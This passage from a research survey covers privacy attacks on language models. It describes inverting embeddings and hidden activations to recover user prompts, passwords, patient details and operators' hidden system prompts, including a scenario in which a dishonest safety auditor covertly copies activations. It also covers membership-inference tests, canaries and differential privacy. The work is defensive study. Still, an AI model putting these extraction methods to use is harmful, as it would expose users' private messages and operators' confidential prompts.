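| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen (one comma missing) | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
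| 4 | Correct, including the comma | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The second guess scores 0.99 with the wrong birthday and town, so a high score doesn't mean the details are right. A score of exactly 1 almost certainly means the whole text is right, and an auditor or a thief can check this without seeing the original.

The method depends heavily on step 2. After 50 rounds, a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered 4% of test texts, while the version that embedded them recovered 52%.

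In the best-known test, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open model. That result came from the most thorough version of the search, which follows several candidate texts at once. The search recovered 41% when it followed only one. With the embedding model that OpenAI offered at the time, the thorough version recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. Embedding five million passages with OpenAI's model to collect the training data cost about $35.

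Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes in which other researchers had placed invented patient names. It recovered only 26% of these excerpts exactly but 89% of the full names. It did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". A patient's name may therefore be easier to recover than the rest of the note, so a low rate of exact matches is little reassurance to patients.

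### What a second team found

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and confirmed the main results. They recovered 94% of the 32-token passages from GTR-base embeddings and 8.1% of the 81-token texts from OpenAI's. They used the inverters that the original researchers had published, so they didn't test whether someone else could train equally good ones.

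Seputis and colleagues also found that an inverter works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The original team had not released its inverter for short texts embedded with OpenAI's model, so they used the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts, while the unreleased inverter had recovered 61%. A thief who doesn't know how long the embedded texts are may need several inverters.

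Seputis and colleagues often got weaker results than the original ones on unfamiliar kinds of text. On news articles, for example, token F1 (a score from 0 to 100 for shared tokens) was 36 instead of 52. They suspect that the original team used different versions of its inverter and smaller samples. The lower figures are probably the better guide to what the public software can do.

The researchers then tried passwords from a 2015 leak, which have no ordinary meaning for an embedding to capture. The inverter for OpenAI's model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The inverter for GTR-base recovered none. In these tests the password was the entire text, and a password in a long support ticket would probably be harder to recover.

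### Newer commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes used the vec2text software to train new inverters for GTR-base and two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each inverter on 800 samples from each of five kinds of text. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
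|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| General instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

*Share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.*

These rates are far below 92%, but newer embeddings are not necessarily safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed only one candidate text. In the original tests on OpenAI's older model, following several candidates raised recovery from 15% to 61%, so an attacker who used more rounds and candidates would probably recover more text here too.

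The 47.4% figure comes from chatbot instructions, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes picked the instructions from a public collection by searching for words such as "symptom" and "hospital". They suspect that repeated phrasings like "What are the symptoms of" made the texts easier to recover. But an exact match also recovers the name of the disease, which is the sensitive part of such a question.

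Rewording the general instructions without changing their meaning lowered recovery for all three models. An inverter may favor the most common phrasing. Code was the hardest to recover, possibly because of its punctuation and because the inverters were trained on ordinary web text. A single wrong bracket also prevents an exact match.

The ranking of the three embedding models is less certain. With 800 samples, chance could move the 24.5% by about three percentage points in either direction, and Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once. The first-guess model they chose for OpenAI's embeddings had trained for 137,000 steps, compared with 46,000 for Mistral's and 34,000 for GTR-base. This difference could explain part of OpenAI's apparent weakness.

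### Why length matters

Because an embedding has a fixed length, a longer text gets fewer numbers per token. Exact matches also become rarer as texts get longer because every token must be correct. An inverter that got each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would recover 38% of 32-token texts completely but only 8% of 81-token texts.

Recovery of individual tokens also gets worse as texts get longer. In the tests on OpenAI's older model, token F1 fell from 96 at 32 tokens to 84 at 81 tokens. That is still enough to reveal most of a message, even though very few messages were recovered without an error.

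Much less is known about long documents. Morris and colleagues tested texts of at most 128 tokens, although popular embedding models accept thousands, so their results don't show that anyone can rebuild a ten-page contract from one embedding. The results are more worrying for short texts such as search queries, chat messages and form entries, which are often private. Many search systems also split long documents into pieces and embed each piece separately, and shorter pieces are easier to invert.

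### When nobody knows which model made the embeddings

Vec2text needs a new inverter for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that instead uses a general language model to propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings come closer to the target. The method recovers the meaning of a text better than its exact wording, and it still has to send its guesses to the embedding model that produced the target. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares a range of inversion methods and finds that they all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

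A thief with a stolen database of embeddings might not know which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. The method relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns, because the patterns reflect what the texts mean. Someone could similarly line up two unlabelled maps of a country, printed at different angles, by matching the arrangement of the towns.

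The thief uses a known model to embed a large collection of unrelated texts, then trains a translator between these embeddings and the stolen ones. Training pushes the translator to produce embeddings that another program can't distinguish from genuine ones. It also requires that translating an embedding there and back returns the original, and that nearby embeddings stay close after translation.

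Jha and colleagues tested 20 pairings of models. In 18 of them, more than 90% of the translated embeddings were closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. This took a million embeddings from each model. In one pairing, they also tried fewer embeddings from the unknown model, and the rate was 81% with 50,000 but 1% with 10,000. A small database may therefore be safe from this method.

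Recovering text from the translated embeddings worked much less well. Jha and colleagues applied an existing inversion method to 50 Enron emails and used GPT-4o to judge whether each result revealed anything about the original. For the best pairing, 80% of the results met this standard, but it is a low one. One email to a man called John was about trades for a particular day, and the recovered text mentioned future transactions and a "John G".

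They also used translated embeddings of hospital records to guess patients' conditions. When the two models were of different types, at least one of ten guesses was right for 9 to 36% of records, compared with 3 to 20% without translation. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore seems to protect the wording of a text but not always its subject. The model may also be easy to guess because, as Morris and colleagues note, many companies use the same few models.

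### Why activations reveal more than answers

A language model's activations contain far more numbers than an embedding. For a 100-token prompt, each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produces about 410,000 numbers.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that these numbers identify the prompt. Let $\mathbf{r}(s; \theta)$ be the activations at the last position when a model with weights $\theta$ processes the prompt $s$. Then, with probability one,

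$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s;\theta) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta)$$

The proof treats the distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. In the usual model designs, this function is smooth in a strict sense, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a line drawn on a dartboard has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by giving an example of weights for which the distance is not zero. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set. The last part of the proof shows that ordinary training steps can't move the weights into it.

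The theorem assumes a model of the standard chatbot design with smooth components, random starting weights and a finite number of training steps. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which different prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical weights. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between activations, so very close ones could become identical when a computer rounds them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activations. They also found no matches when they stored the weights of several models with less precision.

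The SIPIT recovery method works because the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until the activations match the ones being inverted, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token prompts, but trying one position at a time takes at most about a million attempts. SIPIT also uses the model's weights to try the most likely tokens first.

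It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every ten-token prompt tested on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An investigator who has only a model's answer has no comparable way to confirm the first token of a prompt before looking for the second.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports similar success with a different search, which recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2. Most of its mistakes were on common words such as "the", and it recovered content words almost perfectly. The software could also detect its own failures, because a wrong token left an obvious mismatch.

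Both methods require the model's weights and the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position alone are enough in principle to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this for future work.

Activations can leave the computer that produced them. Chat services keep some of a conversation's activations in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new message. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites research in which someone with this cache could recover the user's prompt from a single layer.

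### A safety audit that leaks prompts

Researchers have used activations to detect factual errors, backdoors and prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. A developer might therefore let an outside auditor monitor activations from real conversations without sharing the conversations themselves. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest auditor could do with this access. In the paper's scenario, the auditor carries out the audit as agreed but secretly copies the activations and inverts them later.

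If the auditor also has the weights, software can adjust a stand-in for the prompt until it produces the same activations as the original, then pick the nearest real tokens. Dong and colleagues tested this on 479 short prompts to the 32-layer Llama 2 Chat and compared it with two earlier methods that work from the model's outputs.

| What the attacker has | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from layer 2 | 53% | 88 |
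| Activations from layer 8 | 48% | 83 |
| Activations from layer 16 | 32% | 69 |
| Activations from layer 24 | 27% | 75 |
| Activations from layer 32 | 4% | 56 |
| Next-token probabilities | 25% | 75 |
| Text of answers | 16% | 76 |

*For layer 8, where Dong and colleagues tried two versions of their method, the table gives the one with more exact matches.*

The low figure for the last layer more likely comes from the search, which adjusts all the tokens at once, than from activations there having lost most of the prompt. The methods that recover one token at a time succeeded on GPT-2's last layer, so developers can't assume that activations from deeper layers are safe to share.

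The gap between recovering prompts from activations and recovering them from answers is greatest for long prompts. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama 3 with a token F1 of 87. They recovered none of the long Llama 3 prompts exactly, but the errors often left the meaning intact. In a 384-token message about a family dispute, the software sometimes garbled "boyfriend" but kept nearly everything else, including the writer's pregnancy. For the same message, the answer-based inverter of Zhang and colleagues produced a single question about tension. With a Qwen programming model, Dong and colleagues recovered half or more of the longest coding prompts exactly, depending on the collection.

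An auditor without the weights can still recover text from activations, though it is harder. They can send their own texts to the model, collect the activations and train an inverter on the pairs. An auditor who is building a detector for unsafe behaviour may need this access anyway, so the developer can't easily refuse it. One such inverter exactly recovered 61% of short instructions like those in its training data, 13% of test prompts averaging 89 tokens, and none of the prompts averaging 177 tokens.

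For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained an inverter on about 9,500 examples of general requests. It worked well on people's accounts of their mental health, reaching a token F1 of 91 on activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, but it reached 60 on programming prompts to the same model. People describe their personal problems in fairly similar language. An auditor without the weights therefore recovers the most text when users' messages resemble texts the auditor already has.

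These experiments used public prompt collections and models that anyone can download. They show what an auditor could do with the activations, but none of them was part of a real audit.

### What to send an auditor

An organisation that shares embeddings of short texts, or activations from every position, should assume that the auditor can read much of the text. Elaasar and Lopes advise setting protections and retention limits for stored embeddings according to how sensitive the source text is. Nikolaou and colleagues want a prompt's activations to carry the same data-protection duties as the prompt, though under EU law, whether such duties cover embeddings or activations may depend on who holds them. Either way, a developer that deletes a conversation but leaves its activations with an auditor hasn't fully deleted it.

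Altering the numbers before sharing them is not a reliable defense. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding the numbers in an embedding made vec2text much less accurate and hardly affected search, but they didn't test an inverter trained on rounded embeddings. Random noise also stops basic inverters, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes one that learns to remove it. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 kinds of noise on activations and found none that offered both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

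Sending activations from only the last position would block the methods that recover a prompt token by token, but an auditor could still check a guess. In one of Bell's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, an attacker with a single noisy list of activations picked the right prompt out of 500 candidates more than 90% of the time. That would be enough to confirm that a user had sent a particular message.

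The safest activations to share are those from prompts the auditor wrote, because they contain no user's words. If the test runs on the finished product, they also contain the operator's hidden system prompt. An auditor with the weights and the activations at every position could then recover that prompt word for word, which is rarely possible from the model's answers. The operator may object to this, but it exposes nobody else.

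If the audit has to cover real conversations, the developer can run the auditor's detector on its own computers and send back only a score for each conversation. The auditor then has to trust that the developer ran the detector properly and didn't leave any conversations out.

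## Whether outputs can show that a record was in the training data

Membership inference only tests whether a text an investigator already has was in a model's training data, whereas inverting an answer or an embedding gives the investigator text they didn't have.

Rights holders want to know whether their work was in the training data because a lawsuit over copying needs evidence of copying, and developers rarely reveal what they trained on. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders*, reports that this problem surfaced in late August 2025, when a US federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. People may also want to know whether a developer used their personal records, so that they can object.

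The answer can also harm patients by revealing a diagnosis, as with the HIV clinic's files. Whoever runs the test must already have the record, so the danger is greatest when the record doesn't name the disease. For example, an insurer that has someone's blood values might learn the diagnosis from the test. A wrong result could also do harm, because the insurer might turn away a healthy person who never finds out why.

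### Comparing models that saw a record with models that didn't

Models often give more confident answers for records they trained on. To use this, an outsider has to know how much confidence is unusual, but can't learn that from the target model because its training data is secret. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training "shadow models" on their own data to imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train another model to distinguish its outputs for those records from its outputs for others. They then used this model to judge, from the target's output for a record, whether that record was in the target's training data.

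Shokri and colleagues tried to tell whether a record was in the training data of models that sort records into categories. Google's and Amazon's services built these models automatically from data that customers uploaded. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the median accuracy was 94% with Google's service and 74% with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. With records of hospital stays in Texas, accuracy was above 70%.

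Text needs a more careful comparison, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A model that has never seen a certain web page may still find it predictable if the page consists of stock phrases. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, therefore makes a separate comparison for each record. The tester trains many models, some with the record and some without, and measures the loss $\ell$ of each model on it. Loss is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually occur in the text. The tester then measures the target's loss and calculates

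$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

Suppose models trained without a poem have losses of about 3.0 on it, while models trained with it have losses of about 2.6. If the target's loss is 2.6, the ratio is high and the poem was probably in the training data. But if models have a loss of 2.6 on a different poem whether or not they were trained on it, a loss of 2.6 is no evidence that the target was trained on that poem.

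### How a good test can make mostly false accusations

These tests give each record a score, and the tester labels records that score above a chosen threshold as members, meaning records in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both this rate and the false positive rate.

Many papers summarize a test by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. A test with a fairly good AUC can still be useless for accusing anyone, because an accuser needs a threshold that flags almost no non-members, and the test may flag very few members at that threshold. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, is therefore more relevant.

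Even a low false positive rate can lead to mostly false accusations. Suppose an investigator has 1,000,000 candidate records and the developer used 1,000 of them. The test catches 10% of the members and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It returns 100 true hits and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its accusations are right. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates that are members, the share of accusations that are right is

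$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same test and a pool in which half the records are members, 99% of the accusations would be right. A publisher with independent reasons to suspect a developer can therefore trust a hit much more than someone who tests millions of records to see what turns up.

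### Why early results on language models were misleading

From 2023, researchers reported promising results from tests for training data membership on large language models. One test reached an AUC of 0.74 on passages from Wikipedia and 0.88 on books. They didn't have a list of what the models had trained on, so they treated older texts as likely members and texts published after the developer stopped collecting data as non-members. A test can do well on such a sample just by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

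Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoK* how easy that is by training a simple classifier on the words each text contains, without using the language model. On the Wikipedia passages it reached an AUC of 0.99, far above the real test's 0.74, and its best clues were years such as 2014 and 2023. On the books it reached 0.94, partly by using contractions such as "didn't", which were handled differently in the older and newer texts. At least ten newer tests had relied on samples of this kind.

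In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used a fairer sample. They chose the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, because their training data is public and its creators had held out a random part of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and period. None of the five tests they tried had an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best result was 0.579. When the researchers replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onwards, the same test on the same model reached 0.796.

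Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether the difference in dates fully explains the earlier successes. Either way, the earlier scores are worthless as evidence of memorisation, because the word classifier can beat them without using the model. Meeus and colleagues also tried five newer tests on a fair sample and found them no better than guessing. Samples with mismatched dates remained in use after these warnings. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports results on an updated version of the Wikipedia sample and acknowledges that it probably has the same flaw.

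Membership is also hard to define for text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside Pythia's training data also occurred somewhere in that data. For code, the figure was 76.9%. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a paraphrase of a training text keeps its sensitive information but no longer matches the text.

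Duan and colleagues tested this by replacing 5% of the tokens in training texts with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of texts outside the training data, their best test flagged only 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia articles and 4.0% of the altered research papers. The model had seen nearly all the wording of each altered text, yet the test flagged these texts less often than ones the model had never seen. A novelist who tests a slightly different edition of a book could therefore wrongly conclude that the book was not in the training data.

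### Stronger tests under controlled conditions

These failures might have been due to weak tests, because LiRA required too much compute to run on sizable language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million documents, and used 128 comparison models for each test. When the models went through the data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to test.

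LiRA was also often wrong about the documents it scored highest. In one experiment where half of all documents were members, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents were not. For many single documents, the result could change with the random order in which the model had processed its data. An outside investigator would do no better, because only a large company can train 128 copies of a leading model.

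*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence so far about a released model. The study used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training recipe and data are public. Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched in source, length and difficulty, and picked one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the picked documents swapped in. The model released by the Allen Institute for AI served as the comparison, since it had processed the same data in the same order apart from the swaps.

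The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training left a clear trace on average. Compared with the twin, the new model's per-token probabilities rose about 2% more for inserted documents than for their partners, and the inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that it was a poor guide to whether any one of them had been in the training data. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified 3.8% of members. At that rate, if 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than one in 100 flagged documents would be a member.

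Allowing for the amount of random noise in each document's score raised the share of members caught to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised it further, to 31.4%. With separate thresholds but no allowance for noise, the test caught 52.0% of short posts from question-and-answer sites but only 5.5% of research papers.

Banaei and colleagues also found that a paper's trace was only about a third as strong when they tested the text of its PDF instead of the source file they had used in training, though this estimate is rough. An investigator usually can't know which version a developer collected.

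### From one document to a collection

When the trace of a single document is too faint to show that it was in the training data, an investigator can sometimes get a clear result by combining the traces of many documents. The number of documents needed depends on what the investigator can compare the model with.

| Available for comparison | AUC for a single document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
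|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | – |
| The public version from before the last stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

*Results for OLMo 2 1B. The last column is for a test that detects real use 80% of the time and wrongly reports it 5% of the time.*

No real investigator would have the twin, which exists only because the researchers started from a public training run. Building the model in the third row requires the developer's data and training recipe. An investigator of a closed commercial model would normally have only the access described in the first row, and only if the provider returned token probabilities.

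The low numbers also depend on having comparable documents that the developer did not use. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers into the training data, the model also became more familiar with papers it had not been trained on. This gain was larger than the extra gain from including a paper in the training data. A test that compared 13 papers outside the training data with posts from question-and-answer sites therefore wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have corrected this, because the error affected all of them in the same direction.

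If a publisher has suitable comparison texts, such as articles it wrote in the same period but never released, testing its whole archive is much more promising than testing one article. Testing a whole collection may also suit people who put privacy first. A hospital could find out that a developer had used its files while the result for any single patient remained uncertain, as long as the model had not seen that patient's file many times.

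### Why fine-tuning makes records easier to detect

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually goes through the data about once. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specialised collection, often in several passes. Duan and colleagues note that earlier studies reporting successful tests had mostly examined fine-tuning, or small models of another type, with more than ten passes over the data.

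Controlled experiments suggest that records are much easier to detect when they are repeated in training. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a whole dataset once and another on half of it twice, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. In a separate experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. On OLMo 2, the share of research papers that the test detected at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeats.

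*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) gives the same reasons, noting that fine-tuning can increase privacy risks, while the scale of a language model's training data makes single records hard to detect. A patient is therefore probably in more danger from a small model that a clinic fine-tuned on its own files than from a general chatbot whose web training data included one of those files. Differential privacy can reduce this danger because it limits how well any such test can work.

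Because repetition makes a text easier to detect, rights holders may be able to detect a bestseller that pirates have copied to many websites but not an obscure novel. Developers can't count on later training to remove the evidence. After Banaei and colleagues put OLMo 2 through the full process that turns it into a chat model, 89% of the average trace remained, although single documents became harder to detect.

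### Why a test may not amount to proof

In research, the tester knows which records were in the training data and can count the errors. In a dispute, nobody outside the company knows. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this makes the tests unsuitable as proof against a commercial model. (This is not the team behind the inverter that recovers prompts from many answers.)

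Their argument turns on what a false positive rate means in such a case. An accuser has to show that the model's behaviour on a text $x$ would be very unlikely if the developer had not used $x$. The rate that matters is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\big]$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's training data without $x$, $f$ is a model that the developer might have trained on it, $T$ is the test's score, and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as a hit. To measure this rate, the accuser would have to train the model again and again without $x$. But the accuser doesn't know what else is in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

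Accusers could instead estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on other texts that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how that rate can be wrong for the disputed text. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain poem happen to predict it very well, but every model predicts other unfamiliar texts poorly. The test would produce no false positives on the other texts, but its false positive rate on the poem would be 50%.

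Each way of choosing the other texts also has practical problems. Texts published after the model's training differ in date and subject, as the Wikipedia samples did. An accuser can reduce this difference by using texts from just before and just after the developer stopped collecting data, but then the test doesn't cover older works. The developer's stated cut-off date may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that source much earlier.

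A third option, which its inventors call dataset inference, is to compare published works with unpublished drafts. The final version of an article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it more easily even without having trained on it. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never been trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" far more readily, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias use the name.

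The results from OLMo 2 support this objection. After the model trained on some research papers, other papers it had not seen became more familiar to it, even though no one had published anything about them. In a real dispute, reviews and quotations of the disputed work could strengthen this effect.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were never in the training data. They describe how a developer accused in court could run the auditor's test on such records, show the judge or jury how often it fails, and so discredit even a correct accusation.

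The tests can still help an investigator. A court may accept evidence that a statistician would not consider proof, and a suspicious result could at least support a request to inspect the training data. If the training data is open, the investigator can search it for the text instead of running a test, as OLMoTrace does. Zhang and colleagues also accept membership tests for checking a privacy defence, because a developer or researcher who controls the training can include and exclude records at random and count the test's errors.

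### Markers and memorised passages

Zhang and colleagues allow three kinds of evidence for which an outsider can limit the false positive rate. The first is a canary chosen at random. For example, a publisher could give an article a random nine-digit number before putting it online. Later it measures the model's loss on that number and on the others it might have drawn, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the number, its place in the ranking is a matter of luck. With $N$ possible numbers, the chance that the real one is among the $k$ lowest is

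$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

Counting a place in the lowest 1% as evidence of training therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, regardless of the developer's other data or training method. This holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and the choice didn't affect anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the marker in the page's code, where readers won't see or quote it.

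Canaries can't help an author whose book was already online when the developer collected it. A developer might also strip hidden text from web pages before training. A test with a bound on false accusations can still miss real use. The results on repeated papers suggest that a marker the model saw only once would be easy to miss.

Watermarks work in a similar way but spread the signal through the text. Software randomly divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then writes or rewrites the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and an investigator can calculate how unlikely that preference would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this method can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. A single publisher could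 easily supply 5% of a fine-tuning collection but could hardly supply 5% of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

The third kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, which means getting the model to write out a long passage of the work. If an accuser tries a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$ and there is a much larger set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the chance that a model with no knowledge of the passage produces it is roughly at most

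$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

With 1,000 prompts and a trillion plausible continuations, the chance is one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real sentence, so the formula mainly explains why researchers look for long, unusual passages and use short prompts that don't contain the answer. A famous passage needs extra care because the model may have learned it from a review that quotes the book.

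Extracting a work from a model is strong evidence that the developer trained on it, but an auditor can conclude little from a failed attempt. Hayes and colleagues tried to measure how easily they could extract the 713 training records that LiRA had correctly identified. Even the easiest record would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Many authors whose books a developer used may therefore have no extracted passage to show a court.

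### What courts and regulators rely on

It isn't clear that any court or regulator has yet based a finding on a membership test. In the US lawsuits, evidence of copying has tended to come from other sources. When the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, the court had the training documents. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that the court compared 2,830 questions from them with the publisher's case summaries and found strong circumstantial evidence that Ross had copied 2,243 of the summaries. An appeals court has since ruled against Ross but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

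More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI are pending, and extraction plays a larger part than membership tests in the debate about them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, treat extraction as evidence that a model's weights encode a work in some form. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under that approach, even a membership test that proved the developer had trained on the work would not be enough to show that the model contains a copy of it.

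Courts are still deciding what kinds of technical evidence to accept. In August 2026, a group of authors asked a federal judge in California not to exclude an expert who had used a language model to test whether an AI model memorises their works and styles, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Authors*, 2026). The expert tested for memorisation rather than membership (whether a record was in the training data), but an argument over the test's reliability could affect how courts treat both kinds of test.

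In some cases, the main dispute has moved from whether the developer used the works to whether that use was legal. In the New York lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the judge is considering whether training on copyrighted books and news articles is fair use, as Sag explains in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. If the judge rules that it is, proof that a particular article was in the training data would be much less useful to its publisher.

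Privacy regulators have a more promising use for membership tests. The European Data Protection Board lists them among the attacks that developers could run on their own models. A developer knows which records it used and can hold others back at random before training, so it can measure the test's false positive rate, which outsiders can't. A regulator could ask for those results without identifying anyone in the data.

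## What differential privacy protects, and what it costs auditors

A model that resists today's membership tests may still fail a better one. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a system gives out, and the limit holds for every possible test, including those nobody has invented yet. It also holds no matter who runs the test, so a developer that adopts differential privacy to protect patients makes it harder for an honest auditor to check whether a single record was in the training data.

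### What ε and δ limit

Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many slightly different models. Differential privacy compares the models that could result from a dataset $D$ with those that could result from $D'$, which differs from $D$ in one record. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible results,

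$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Leaving δ aside, no result can be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely with the record as without it, or vice versa. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε were zero, no record could have any effect and the model would learn nothing. δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and developers usually set it very low.

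The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let $S$ be all the models for which a test flags a certain record. The chance that training produces a model in $S$ is the test's true positive rate (TPR) if the record is in the data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it isn't. So

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

| ε | $e^\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
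|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit |

*With negligible δ.*

For ε = 8 the formula gives a ceiling of 2,981%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the models that the test does not flag gives a second ceiling, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε that offers no useful guarantee against this kind of test.

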